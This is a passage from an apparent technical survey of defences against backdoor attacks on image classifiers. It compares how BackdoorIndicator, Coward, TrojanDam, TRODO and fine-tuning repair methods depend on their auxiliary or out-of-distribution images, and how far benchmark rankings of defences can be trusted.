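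These findings also seem to conflict with the TRODO scanner's assumption that a clean model gives almost equal probability to every class for an OOD image. But TRODO scans models trained on a whole dataset, whereas a client's model has just trained on an uneven share of one, which may bias it towards the classes that client holds.

The table gives the percentage of malicious updates caught, then the percentage of honest updates flagged. Each round had ten clients, and one attacker used a simple visible trigger.

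| Training data | $\alpha$ | Flame | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 99.0 / 33.4 | 97.5 / 23.0 | 99.0 / 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 62.0 / 37.5 | 93.0 / 31.0 | 99.0 / 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 97.0 / 22.6 | 95.0 / 47.0 | 98.0 / 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 5.0 / 32.8 | 76.0 / 43.6 | 98.0 / 8.6 |
| EMNIST | 0.9 | 100.0 / 22.0 | 99.0 / 57.8 | 98.0 / 1.6 |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 9.0 / 32.1 | 96.0 / 45.6 | 98.0 / 8.3 |

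BackdoorIndicator's false alarms did surprisingly little damage to the shared model. On CIFAR-10, the server discarded two or three honest updates in a typical round, yet clean accuracy ended at 91.2 to 91.5 percent, slightly above the 90.4 to 90.8 percent with Coward. The false alarms may instead harm individual clients with unusual data. If the server keeps discarding such a client's updates, the shared model learns little from that client, and the loss might not show up in average accuracy over the whole test set.

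Missed attackers did more visible harm. At $\alpha = 0.6$ on CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator caught 94 percent of the malicious updates, but the ASR still reached 35.3 percent. The attack lasted 200 rounds, so an attacker who took part in every round would have got about 12 poisoned updates past the server. Coward caught 99 percent, and the ASR was 9.9 percent. That figure probably overstates what remained of the backdoor. Successful defences in these tests end near 10 percent on ten-class datasets and near 1 percent on CIFAR-100, which is what a clean model would score if the tester counted images that already belong to the target class.

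### How Coward turns the test around

Coward relies on what Li and colleagues call the collision effect, in which training a second backdoor into a model weakens an earlier one with a different target. They planted a WaNet backdoor with target class 1 in a CIFAR-10 model, then trained in a second backdoor with a pixel pattern and target class 0. The first backdoor's success rate fell steadily, and much faster than under ordinary fine-tuning. This is consistent with Li and Dai's observation, since the second backdoor ties the shared region of feature space to a new label and so breaks its link to the old one.

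In Coward, Li and colleagues have the server plant a backdoor, which they call a watermark, that an attacker's training should destroy. The server treats a client as suspect if its model has lost the watermark, whereas in BackdoorIndicator a client is suspect if its model has retained the planted task too well.

The server first teaches the model a fixed label for each class of OOD images. With EMNIST digits and a CIFAR-10 model, every "0" becomes an "airplane", every "1" an "automobile" and so on. The pairing has no meaning, but it stays the same from round to round, which avoids the disorder of random labels. The server then adds a trigger to a fifth of the images and teaches the model to assign all of these to one class $m$. The training minimises

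$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \in D_p}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_i;w),\,\pi(y_i)\big) + \sum_{i \in D_w}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\tilde{x}_i;w),\,m\big) + \lambda\,\lVert w - w^{t}\rVert_2$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error, and $\pi$ is the fixed pairing of OOD classes with the model's classes. $D_p$ is the set of OOD images, $D_w$ is the part that receives the trigger, and $\tilde{x}_i$ is an image with the trigger added. The last term keeps the new weights $w$ close to those of the current shared model, $w^t$.

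After the clients return their models, the server measures what share of the watermarked images each model assigns to $m$ and discards any model that scores below 5 percent. With ten classes, a model that spread its answers evenly would score 10 percent and pass, so Coward doesn't flag a client for partly forgetting the watermark. Malicious models fall below the threshold because they assign nearly all the watermarked images to the attacker's target. Most honest clients stayed above 50 percent in Li and colleagues' tests.

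OOD prediction bias is less of a problem here. An honest model may assign most plain digits to "frog", but the watermark's trigger usually overrides this bias. A bias towards $m$ even helps the client pass. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining false alarms to honest clients with very uneven data, whose training erases more of the watermark.

### What Coward still needs from its images and settings

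Coward uses 1,000 out-of-distribution images by default, taken from EMNIST for models trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and from greyscale CIFAR-10 for models trained on EMNIST. With 200 images, it flagged 23.7 percent of honest updates, compared with 2.2 percent with 500 and 4.2 percent with 1,000. Images of the same class must get the same label, so the server needs a set sorted into classes, which BackdoorIndicator does not require.

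Giving both methods the same images was fair in one sense, but one method may work less well with a dataset that suits the other. Li and Dai also suggest CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 model, and BackdoorIndicator flagged fewer honest clients with them than with EMNIST.

Li and colleagues tried thresholds from 1 to 20 percent on CIFAR-10. The share of malicious updates caught stayed between 98 and 100 percent, while false alarms rose from 1.3 to 13.9 percent. They recommend 5 percent and used it for every dataset. The choice of watermark label $m$ also affected false alarms, although they describe it as a free choice. With the attacker's target fixed at class 0, they tried each of the other nine classes as $m$, and false alarms ranged from 4.0 percent for class 8, the default, to 17.8 percent for class 9. A server with no knowledge of the attacks or the clients' data would have no obvious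 way to find the best label, so it should expect more false alarms than the main results show. Some of the difference between labels could be chance, although nominally identical settings elsewhere in the same series varied only from 2.4 to 4.2 percent.

These nine tests omit the case where the attacker and server choose the same class. Li and Dai's observation suggests that the attacker's training would then help preserve the watermark, so the malicious client should pass. With ten classes, this would happen by chance one time in ten. The server could limit the damage by changing the label between rounds, but an attacker with a fixed target would still pass occasionally.

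Li and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to guess $m$ and plants a copy of the watermark to keep its score high. When the attacker changed its guess every round, Coward caught only 62.5 percent of the malicious updates, but the backdoor's success rate in the shared model was still low, at 22.9 percent. The copied watermark interfered with the attacker's own backdoor, whose success rate in the attacker's local model fell from 98.9 to 73.9 percent.

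Results were less even for other attacks. On CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator missed nearly half the updates from Neurotoxin with a faint blended trigger, and the final ASR was 79.1 percent. Coward caught 99.5 percent of the updates and held the ASR to 4.1 percent. Against Chameleon, which makes the internal features of triggered images resemble those of ordinary ones, Coward caught more updates than BackdoorIndicator (94.5 against 87.0 percent) but ended with a higher ASR (26.1 against 8.4 percent). A higher detection rate evidently doesn't guarantee a lower ASR, perhaps because a few updates cause most of the damage or because the effects of late updates have less time to fade.

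Li and colleagues also say Coward catches over 99 percent of malicious updates when there are many attackers, but that figure applies to attackers who share a target. When 70 percent of the clients were malicious and pursued different targets, Coward caught 86.2 percent. With so many targets, some attackers may have chosen the watermark's own class, which would explain at least part of the drop.

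### TrojanDam and the problem of early rounds

Dai and Li, who designed BackdoorIndicator, later reported a weakness in it with colleagues in *TrojanDam* (2025). When an attacker took part throughout training, BackdoorIndicator missed many poisoned updates in the early rounds, and the backdoor's success rate climbed to 40 percent before detection became reliable. FreqFed, another detector, worked better early in training than later. It caught about 80 percent of the poisoned updates in the first 100 rounds, but those it missed gradually changed the shared model, and later ones became harder to recognise.

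Coward's detection rates do not show whether it avoids this problem. Its main tests, like BackdoorIndicator's, start the attack at round 1,000, when the model has already learned most of its task. They end at round 1,200.

Dai and colleagues concluded that a server can't expect to catch every poisoned update over a long period. TrojanDam therefore tries to fill the part of the model where a backdoor would otherwise remain undisturbed, and doesn't try to identify attackers.

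Some neurons in a model are called redundant because they contribute little to the main task. Honest training mainly changes a small share of the weights and leaves most of the others almost unchanged, so an attacker's changes to those others persist after averaging. In one test of the Neurotoxin attack, a single attacker started at round 800 and avoided the 10 percent of weights that honest training changes most. By round 880, the backdoor worked on 66.4 percent of triggered images, more than twice the rate for an attacker who trained normally.

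Dai and colleagues first tried to activate the redundant neurons in ordinary, centralised training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 mixed with CIFAR-100 images that had random labels, and changed those labels at regular intervals so that the model always had new ones to learn. Afterwards, CIFAR-10 images produced large gradients in many more neurons than before, so training would now change these neurons too. Neither CIFAR-10 nor CIFAR-100 alone had this effect.

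A federated server has no CIFAR-10 images to put in the mixture, so TrojanDam uses two sets of OOD images:

$$D_f = \{(x_i + n_i,\ y_i)\}, \qquad D_s = \{(x_j,\ G^{t}(x_j))\}$$

The flood set $D_f$ replaces the randomly labelled images. Each of its images gets fresh noise $n_i$ and a new random label $y_i$ in every round. The shadow set $D_s$ stands in for the clients' data. Its labels are the predictions of the current shared model $G^t$, so a leopard image might be labelled "cat". This uses OOD prediction bias. If the model confidently classifies an unfamiliar image as a cat, its internal features for that image should resemble those for real cats. Dai and colleagues checked this by plotting the features of 300 CIFAR-10 images beside those of CIFAR-100 images that the model had assigned to the same classes, and the two groups of features clustered together.

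Using more flood images eventually activates more neurons, but it takes longer. In the centralised tests, 1,000 images had activated only about 20,000 neurons after 30 rounds, less than half as many as 300 images had, but over 140,000 after 100 rounds. Because an attack could begin before the larger set catches up, TrojanDam trains only a small share of the model.

The server selects this share of the weights from the convolution kernels, the small filters that detect visual features. It computes the gradient once for flood and shadow images together and once for shadow images alone. A kernel with a large difference between the two responds strongly to the random labels but matters little to the main task, so it is likely to contain a backdoor. Training 15 percent of the weights this way with 300 flood images activated over 80,000 neurons, about twice as many as training the whole model,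 and was ahead of every alternative after eight rounds.

The server then trains the selected kernels on both sets, with a penalty for moving far from the previous model, and restores the batch normalisation statistics. Honest clients' training now also changes these kernels, so their updates can counteract the attacker's when the server averages them. Before averaging, the server shrinks any update longer than the average to the average length, which prevents an attacker from dominating the average with a very large update. TrojanDam has no detection threshold, but users must still choose the share of weights to train, the size of the flood set and the strength of the penalty.

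Dai and colleagues tested TrojanDam on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EMNIST, using ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG16 networks. They report that it suppressed backdoors better than several leading defences when the attacker took part for many rounds. TrojanDam does not flag clients, so it has no true or false positive rate to compare with Coward's. The two defences therefore have to be compared on the ASR and clean accuracy of the final shared model, with attacks that begin at the same round.

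The shadow set may be the weak point in early training, the period that prompted the new design. The shared model labels the set, and in the first rounds that model can barely distinguish one class from another. Dai and colleagues checked the features using a well-trained model and CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much like CIFAR-10's. Their check therefore gives little evidence of how well an untrained model's labels, or less similar images such as handwritten letters, would stand in for the clients' data.

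## Experiments that change only the auxiliary dataset

A tester can measure how much a defence depends on its auxiliary images by running it several times on the same victim models and changing only those images. Researchers have done this for repair methods, for the TRODO scanner and for the three federated defences. Changing the images shifted TRODO's accuracy by as much as 24 points, and in several tests it also changed which defence performed best.

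### Repairing CIFAR-10 models with four kinds of images

Wei and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They trained victim models with seven attacks, including BadNets, Blended and WaNet, and repaired them with seven purification methods: ANP, NPD, SAU, plain fine-tuning (FT) and three refinements of it. FT-SAM searches for weights that still work well after small changes, FST moves the final layer's weights away from their poisoned values, and NAD uses a second network to guide the fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues gave every method auxiliary images equal in number to 5 percent of the training set and repeated each experiment in their main comparison five times. Clean images that the model had seen in training gave the highest clean accuracy with every method. Defenders can rarely be sure of having such images, so the differences between the unseen sets matter more in practice.

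The table gives clean accuracy (ACC), in percent, after six of the methods repaired a BadNets model trained on CIFAR-10. The reserved images are in-distribution (ID) images that the model had not seen. The last column adds Guided Input Calibration (GIC), which adjusts the images to suit the victim model.

| Method | Reserved | Altered brightness | Synthetic | External | External with GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
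| FT-SAM | 90.20 | 89.72 | 87.82 | 79.66 | 86.99 |
| ANP | 89.03 | 86.91 | 88.44 | 82.74 | 86.48 |
| FT | 88.72 | 88.23 | 86.19 | 76.42 | 85.06 |
| NPD | 87.85 | 87.58 | 87.30 | 84.33 | 86.06 |
| SAU | 86.79 | 87.58 | 88.50 | 79.87 | 83.98 |
| FST | 86.53 | 86.31 | 85.04 | 77.55 | 84.35 |

FT-SAM ranked first and NPD fourth with reserved images, and they swapped places with external images. FT-SAM lost 10.5 points of accuracy and NPD only 3.5, probably because NPD makes smaller changes to the weights. The two rankings of the defences have a Spearman correlation of 0.09, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. A tester who used only reserved images would recommend FT-SAM, but a defender who then applied it with images from the web would get a model 4.7 points less accurate than with NPD.

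All six methods removed this backdoor, keeping the attack success rate (ASR) below 2 percent with both sets of images. The ranking therefore depends only on clean accuracy, and it might differ for an attack that is harder to remove. Some methods also score too close together to rank reliably. FT-SAM and SAU are 0.2 points apart with external images, and Wei and colleagues give no error bars for these figures. The reversal between FT-SAM and NPD is much larger, from a 2.4-point lead for one to a 4.7-point lead for the other.

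Distance from the training data does not explain the drops in clean accuracy well. Wei and colleagues plotted the victim model's internal features with t-SNE, a method that turns long vectors into points on a flat picture. Synthetic and external images both lay far from the training images, and images with altered brightness lay closer. Yet the six methods' clean accuracy was on average only 1.0 point lower with synthetic images than with reserved images, and 8.1 points lower with external images. SAU even did better with synthetic images than with reserved ones. Part of the drop with external images may come from their imperfect labels.

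GIC changed the order again. FT-SAM moved from fourth to first, NPD from first to third and SAU from third to last. The new order is close to the one for reserved images (rank correlation 0.89), as one would expect if GIC makes external images more like the training data. The methods that had lost the most also regained the most, with GIC adding 8.6 points for plain fine-tuning and 7.3 for FT-SAM but only 1.7 for NPD. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 7.9 points to 3.0.

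Despite these gains, GIC raised the ASR for four of the six methods with external images, though never by more than 0.7 points. Wei and colleagues think calibrated images lose some of the benefit of unfamiliar ones.

They also tested FT-SAM with external images against five other attacks. Before GIC, clean accuracy ranged from 79.7 percent for BadNets to 85.1 percent for Input-aware, an attack that generates a different trigger for each image. GIC raised it by 4.3 to 8.3 points. ASR stayed near 10 percent for Blended, with or without GIC, and ended below 4 percent for all the other attacks.

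### A low attack success rate on a ruined model

Wei and colleagues tested FT-SAM with synthetic images on GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. On a BadNets model trained on GTSRB, the repair left an ASR of 0.4 percent and a clean accuracy of 90.1 percent, which GIC raised to 96.6 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR fell to 0.04 percent, but clean accuracy was only 15.39 percent before GIC and 39.6 percent after it. The other two attacks in this test, Blended and Input-aware, gave similar results, with clean accuracies of 18.6 and 22.0 percent before GIC and 43.1 and 45.0 percent after it.

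Poor synthetic images are the most obvious explanation for the low accuracy, but the fixed 5 percent share may also have contributed. That share gives a defender 250 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only 25 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. Wei and colleagues report only synthetic images in their main results for Tiny ImageNet, so the effect of the generator can't be separated from the effect of having few images per class. The kind of image must account for some of the problem, because GIC more than doubled the accuracy without adding images.

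### TRODO with four OOD datasets

Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO with four out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets on ResNet-18 models. The table gives the percentage of models that TRODO classified correctly, with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the training set and the OOD dataset in brackets. The last two columns show results from the paper's main comparison for TRODO-Zero and the best rival scanner. MM-BD measures how far a model's score for one class can rise above the others, FreeEagle looks for a class that the model's internal features favour unusually strongly, and UMD reconstructs likely triggers for pairs of classes.

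| Training set | FashionMNIST | SVHN | STL-10 | Tiny ImageNet | TRODO-Zero | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.6 (67) | 92.3 (118) | 70.9 (134) | 91.2 (108) | 80.9 | 85.2 (MM-BD) |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.7 (145) | 82.6 (92) | 96.8 (76) | 91.0 (72) | 82.7 | 82.0 (FreeEagle) |
| GTSRB | 80.4 (156) | 84.3 (105) | 95.2 (86) | 96.6 (84) | 84.8 | 81.4 (UMD) |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.5 (138) | 74.3 (124) | 82.0 (91) | 86.7 (79) | 75.5 | 88.5 (MM-BD) |
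| PubFig | 72.1 (120) | 73.2 (137) | 85.4 (89) | 88.1 (96) | 73.2 | 67.9 (UMD) |

The choice of auxiliary dataset determined whether TRODO came first for three of the five training sets. On MNIST models, TRODO beat every rival with three of the auxiliary datasets, but with STL-10 it fell to fourth place, 14 points behind MM-BD. On CIFAR-10 models, STL-10 was the best choice, and FashionMNIST, the best choice for MNIST, put TRODO behind FreeEagle. On GTSRB models, TRODO was one point behind UMD with FashionMNIST but had a clear lead with the other three datasets. With every auxiliary dataset, TRODO lost to MM-BD on CIFAR-100 and beat all its rivals on PubFig.

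The MNIST reversal is much better supported than the other two. Each score comes from 320 models. At an accuracy of 80 percent, the luck of which models are in the test gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{320}} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2 points. The 14-point gap on MNIST is far too large to be chance. FreeEagle's lead on CIFAR-10 amounts to about 11 models and UMD's lead on GTSRB to about three, so another sample of models could erase either of them. TRODO's own range, 24 points on MNIST and 18 on CIFAR-10, is also well beyond chance.

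Accuracy alone doesn't show whether TRODO missed backdoors or raised false alarms with the weaker datasets. With FashionMNIST, it misclassified about 68 of the 320 CIFAR-10 models, 160 of which had a backdoor. If all 68 errors were missed backdoors, TRODO caught only 57.5 percent of the backdoored models. If all were false alarms, it caught every backdoored model but also flagged 42.5 percent of the clean ones. A defender could lower the threshold to miss fewer backdoors or raise it to reduce false alarms.

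### Whether nearer images work better

Mirzaei and colleagues conclude from this test that near-OOD data are more effective, and most of the results support this. The four auxiliary datasets form six pairs for each training set, or 30 pairs in all. In 26 of these, the dataset with the lower FID gave the higher accuracy, including all six pairs for GTSRB and all six for CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-10, however, STL-10 beat Tiny ImageNet by nearly six points despite being slightly farther away. On MNIST, SVHN narrowly beat the closer Tiny ImageNet. On PubFig, Tiny ImageNet beat the closer STL-10, and SVHN beat the closer FashionMNIST.

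The 26 pairs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because most of them repeat one comparison. STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet contain photographs of many kinds of object, while FashionMNIST and SVHN contain clothes and digits. For the four training sets other than MNIST, both photograph sets always had a lower FID and a higher accuracy than the other two, which accounts for 16 of the 26 pairs. Within the two groups, the dataset with the lower FID was the better one in only five of eight cases, hardly more than expected by chance. FID thus helped to distinguish suitable kinds of images from unsuitable ones, but it gave little help in choosing between two datasets of the same kind.

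A given FID value also doesn't mean the same thing for different training sets. SVHN lies 118 from MNIST and gave an accuracy of 92.3 percent, while FashionMNIST lies 120 from PubFig and gave 72.1 percent. Mirzaei and colleagues also calculated the distances between the original datasets, but TRODO distorts the images harshly before using them, and the distorted images may lie at quite different distances from the training data.

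### The overlap between STL-10 and CIFAR-10

TRODO got its best result on CIFAR-10 models when it used STL-10, which shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The remaining class is monkeys in STL-10 and frogs in CIFAR-10. If OOD data must come from new classes, about nine-tenths of STL-10 is not OOD for a CIFAR-10 model.

TRODO's distortions are supposed to remove this problem, but the model may still partly recognise a warped and rotated lorry. If so, the 96.8 percent could come partly from ID images that the distortions failed to disguise, and a dataset of equally similar photographs of other things might do less well. Comparing a scan that uses only the monkeys with one that uses the other nine classes would show whether the overlap matters, but Mirzaei and colleagues did not report this comparison.

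If the overlap does help, the advice to choose near-OOD data becomes less useful. A defender must know the model's classes to find photographs of them, and a defender who has such photographs could also use them to repair the model by fine-tuning.

### Which data TRODO had in this test

The Tiny ImageNet column is also hard to reconcile with the caption. Its five scores are identical to the main results for TRODO, the version that has clean images from the training distribution. But Mirzaei and colleagues state in the caption that each of the four datasets provided both the calibration data and the OOD images for the scan. A scanner that uses Tiny ImageNet for both is TRODO-Zero, which scored 8 to 15 points lower.

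Perhaps the scans used distorted training images throughout, and the four datasets were used only for calibration. That would explain the Tiny ImageNet column but not the others, because calibration barely differed between the four datasets and is unlikely to have changed accuracy by 18 or 24 points. Neither reading fits all the figures, so it is unclear what data was available in this test.

Whether TRODO has clean training images affects its ranking. On MNIST models, TRODO with clean training images leads MM-BD by six points, while TRODO-Zero trails it by more than four. MM-BD needs no clean images, so TRODO-Zero is the fairer comparison. On CIFAR-10, TRODO-Zero leads FreeEagle by only 0.7 points. If the scores for all four datasets depend on clean training images, a defender without any should expect lower scores.

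### Settings chosen for one dataset

TRODO's default settings may also favour Tiny ImageNet. Mirzaei and colleagues varied the confidence target that fixes the scanner's radius from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, keeping everything else at its default. On CIFAR-10 models, the accuracies were 88.0, 79.7, 85.6, 91.0, 81.0, 87.5 and 77.4 percent. The default target of 0.5 was best for four of the five training sets, and 0.6 was better for PubFig.

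Another OOD dataset might work best with a target of 0.3 or 0.7, in which case a test at 0.5 would underrate it. Accuracy would normally change smoothly with a setting, but here it jumped by up to ten points from one step to the next. Ten repeats of the default test on CIFAR-10 had a spread of only about 1.5 points, so they do not seem to capture all of the instability. A difference of five or six points between two OOD datasets, such as STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet on CIFAR-10, may therefore have little to do with the images.

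### Other images for BackdoorIndicator and Coward

Li and colleagues tested BackdoorIndicator and Coward in federated learning, giving both methods the same OOD images and trying three OOD sets for each training set. Both methods caught at least 95 percent of the malicious updates in every case. The false alarm rates, shown in the table as the percentage of honest updates that each method flagged, differed far more.

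| Training data | OOD images | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | EMNIST | 24.0 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 57.4 | 12.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 44.6 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | EMNIST | 34.0 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 60.0 | 4.4 |
| EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | 57.8 | 2.2 |
| EMNIST | CIFAR-100 | 58.7 | 1.5 |
| EMNIST | Noise | 73.5 | 4.8 |

Coward flagged fewer honest updates in all nine comparisons, but the choice of images changed the margin, from 7.5 points with CIFAR-100 images on CIFAR-10 to almost 69 with noise on EMNIST. Li and Dai had suggested that random noise would work as OOD data. Noise does catch attackers, but in a CIFAR-10 round with nine honest clients, a false alarm rate of 57.4 percent means the server discards about five of their updates.

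Li and colleagues write that BackdoorIndicator gets worse as the OOD images move away from the training data. Noise was its worst choice for all three training sets. But on CIFAR-100, it flagged fewer honest updates with handwritten characters than with CIFAR-10 photographs, which look much more like the training images. Coward did best on CIFAR-100 with noise. The small differences between Coward's results with different OOD datasets may be due to chance, since its false alarm rate with EMNIST on CIFAR-10 was 7.3 percent in this test and 3.9 percent in the main results for what appears to be the same setting.

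The final models hardly differed. Every combination kept the ASR close to a clean model's, and clean accuracy varied by less than two points for any one training set. Some choices of images led the server to discard most of the honest clients' work, but a tester who reported only ASR and clean accuracy would have concluded that the choice made no difference.

### Other images for TrojanDam

Dai and colleagues varied the source of TrojanDam's two image sets, the randomly labelled flood set and the shadow set that stands in for the clients' data. They tested a CIFAR-10 model against a Blended backdoor that the attacker trained with Chameleon. One source was 300K Random, a large collection of miscellaneous web images. The table gives the ASR at the end of the attack.

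| Flood images | Shadow images from CIFAR-100 | Shadow images from 300K Random |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 22.6 | 22.9 |
| 300K Random | 28.6 | 22.9 |
| Noise | 55.7 | 63.3 |
| EMNIST | 65.0 | 72.1 |

The defence worked with either collection of photographs, but with noise or handwritten characters (EMNIST), the ASR more than doubled in most cases. Dai and colleagues attribute EMNIST's weak result to its lack of visual variety, because nearly every pixel is either ink or background. Distance from the training data would not explain why noise did better than EMNIST. Dai and colleagues did not try EMNIST or noise as shadow images, because those images vary too little for the shared model to sort them into different classes.

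In the main comparison for the same attack, TrojanDam came first among nine defences with an ASR of 22.6 percent, followed by BackdoorIndicator with 40.8, DeepSight with 43.7 and FreqFed with 49.9. DeepSight and FreqFed compare the clients' updates and need no OOD images. With EMNIST or noise as its flood set, TrojanDam would have come fourth. Dai and colleagues mention only that it would still beat two weaker defences, FoolsGold and Flame. The comparison with BackdoorIndicator is not quite fair, because that method also depends on OOD images and its images stayed the same.

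The number of flood images mattered too. In a long attack that Dai and colleagues ran with Neurotoxin, the ASR took 588 rounds to reach 35 percent with 200 images, 1,874 with 400 and 2,104 with 800. Clean accuracy fell from 89.0 percent with 200 images to 86.7 percent with 800, compared with 90.2 percent when there was no attack. Most of the protection therefore came from the first 400 images, but clean accuracy kept falling as more were added.

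### Attacks and images that interact

None of these tests shows whether the dataset that worked best would also work best against another attack. Dai and colleagues varied the source of TrojanDam's images but used only one attack, and Wei and colleagues' detailed ranking of repair methods covers only BadNets. Mirzaei and colleagues used eight attacks but report only the average across them for each OOD dataset.

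Averaging results across attacks can hide reversals between them. In Pang and colleagues' distillation tests, the OOD images that worked best against WaNet worked worst against Blended. TRODO could have similar reversals, since even with its default images its accuracy on CIFAR-10 models ranged from 78.8 percent for SIG to 100 percent for WaNet. Finding them would require a separate result for each pairing of attack and auxiliary dataset. With four auxiliary datasets and eight attacks, that is 32 combinations for every training set, whereas changing one factor at a time from a common starting point takes 11.

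## Comparisons of many defences under one protocol

In most of the tests described so far, researchers were presenting their own defence and chose its rivals, the attacks and the settings. A benchmark removes some of that freedom by running many defences on the same victim models under one set of rules, which must also fix what data each defence receives. The two largest comparisons of defences for image classifiers use clean in-distribution (ID) images, and neither includes TRODO or Pang and colleagues' distillation. They therefore provide little evidence about which out-of-distribution (OOD) images work best, but a good deal about how far a ranking of defences can be trusted.

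### BackdoorBench and its clean images

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested eight attacks, each with no defence and against nine defences, at five poisoning rates from 0.1 to 10 percent, on five network architectures and four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet), which makes 8,000 combinations. The extended version (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, and results for 12 attacks and 16 defences. With five poisoning rates, four architectures and four datasets, the full grid would have 15,360 combinations, and the paper reports results for 11,492, about three-quarters of them. Some defences can't run in every setting. For example, ANP reads the batch normalisation layers, which a vision transformer doesn't have.

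The 2024 version classifies defences by their inputs, which can be a subset of clean images, the backdoored model or the poisoned training set. It lists 23 of the 32 defences as receiving clean images. It has no category for OOD images, so a scanner like TRODO-Zero would not fit without a new rule.

In BackdoorBench, the defences based on fine-tuning use a clean subset equal to 5 percent of the training data, the same share that Wei and colleagues later used. The model seems to have seen these images in training. In one test on CIFAR-10, a model trained on 5 percent poisoned data classified 99 percent of the subset correctly before any repair, whereas a clean model of the same architecture reaches about 94 percent on test images. Seen images gave the best clean accuracy in Wei and colleagues' tests, so BackdoorBench's fine-tuning scores are closer to a best case than to what a defender with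 images from the web should expect.

The rule is at least the same for every fine-tuning method. The benchmark's website also provides the trained victim models and the poisoned data, so other researchers can test a new defence, or an old one with new auxiliary images, on the same models that produced the published results.

### Stronger poisoning can be easier to remove

On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that backdoors mostly became harder to remove with filtering defences as the attacker poisoned more of the training data, since a filter that misses a fixed share of the poisoned images lets more through when there are more of them. For plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse (which reconstructs a likely trigger and then trains the model to ignore it), the attack success rate (ASR) after the defence first rose with the poisoning rate and then, unexpectedly, fell sharply.

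Wu and colleagues studied this with LC, a clean-label attack. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, the model already classified 99 percent of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct and left the backdoor mostly intact. At 10 percent, the model's accuracy on those images was only 92 percent, so fine-tuning changed the weights much more and damaged the backdoor. Wei and colleagues suggested that the same effect occurs with external images.

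The most extreme case was the ABL defence, which trains on the suspect dataset, sets aside the images the model learns fastest, on the assumption that they are poisoned, and later trains the model to unlearn them. Against the LC attack, none of the 500 images it set aside were poisoned at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, but all of them were at 10 percent, so testing at only one of these rates would have made ABL look either useless or excellent.

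Results also depend on the network architecture. In the 2022 tests on CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning was the best choice for MobileNetV3-Large, but most defences failed to remove backdoors from PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19, with ANP as the exception. Several attacks, including BadNets, failed to plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3, so a low ASR on that network doesn't show that a defence worked. Wu and colleagues trained every network with the same basic recipe, and EfficientNet-B3 reached a clean accuracy of only 64.7 percent on CIFAR-10.

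### From CIFAR-100 to ImageNet-1K

Abad and colleagues, whose literature survey appeared earlier, also tested 16 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor (whose trigger is a small pattern optimised to mislead a network) and Narcissus (a clean-label attack). They poisoned 0.5, 1, 5 or 20 percent of the training data where the attack allowed it, and also ran the defences with no poisoning.

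Their data rule was looser than BackdoorBench's. Every defender has a clean set of images that were not used in training, and each defence otherwise keeps the assumptions of its original paper. For example, defences that filter the training set are given that set, while those that repair a trained model are given the model. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments follow no single threat model. The results therefore compare each method together with the data it was given, and a defender who lacks that data can't use the ranking.

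They also ran every defence with the default settings in its published code. They consider this the only fair option, but add that it probably made several defences look worse than they are.

The table gives results, in percent, for selected defences at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, averaged over architectures and attacks. PDB plants a harmless backdoor of its own during training to override the attacker's. TR (Trap and Replace) confines the backdoor to one part of the network and then replaces that part. I-BAU searches for trigger-like changes and trains the model to resist them. BadExpert filters out suspicious images when the model is in use, while Spectral Signatures does so before the final training. Meta-Sift picks out a subset of the training set that is likely to be clean.

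| Defence | CIFAR-100, ACC | CIFAR-100, ASR | ImageNet-1K, ACC | ImageNet-1K, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 62.2 | 22.0 | did not finish | did not finish |
| NAD | 61.8 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| TR | 53.3 | 17.9 | 14.4 | 11.0 |
| I-BAU | 38.6 | 25.9 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| BadExpert | 82.2 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
| Spectral Signatures | 55.0 | 79.6 | 15.5 | 97.7 |
| Meta-Sift | 12.2 | 47.5 | 71.1 | 0.5 |

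On CIFAR-100, NAD and PDB best balanced clean accuracy against attack success rate (ASR), and both also did well on MNIST. On ImageNet-1K, NAD left the model unusable and PDB did not finish within the time limit. Only Meta-Sift kept clean accuracy high and ASR near zero on ImageNet-1K, and it did so on all four architectures. But it was one of the worst defences on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy stayed between 9 and 13 percent and its ASR reached 68.3 percent at the highest poisoning rate.

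Meta-Sift's default settings may not suit CIFAR-100. Its accuracy there was only 12.6 percent even with nothing poisoned, so the attacks can't explain the low accuracy. Dataset difficulty can't explain the reversal either, because CIFAR-100 is the easier of the two datasets. If the settings are the problem, tuning them might completely change Meta-Sift's place in the ranking, and the same could be true of NAD on ImageNet-1K.

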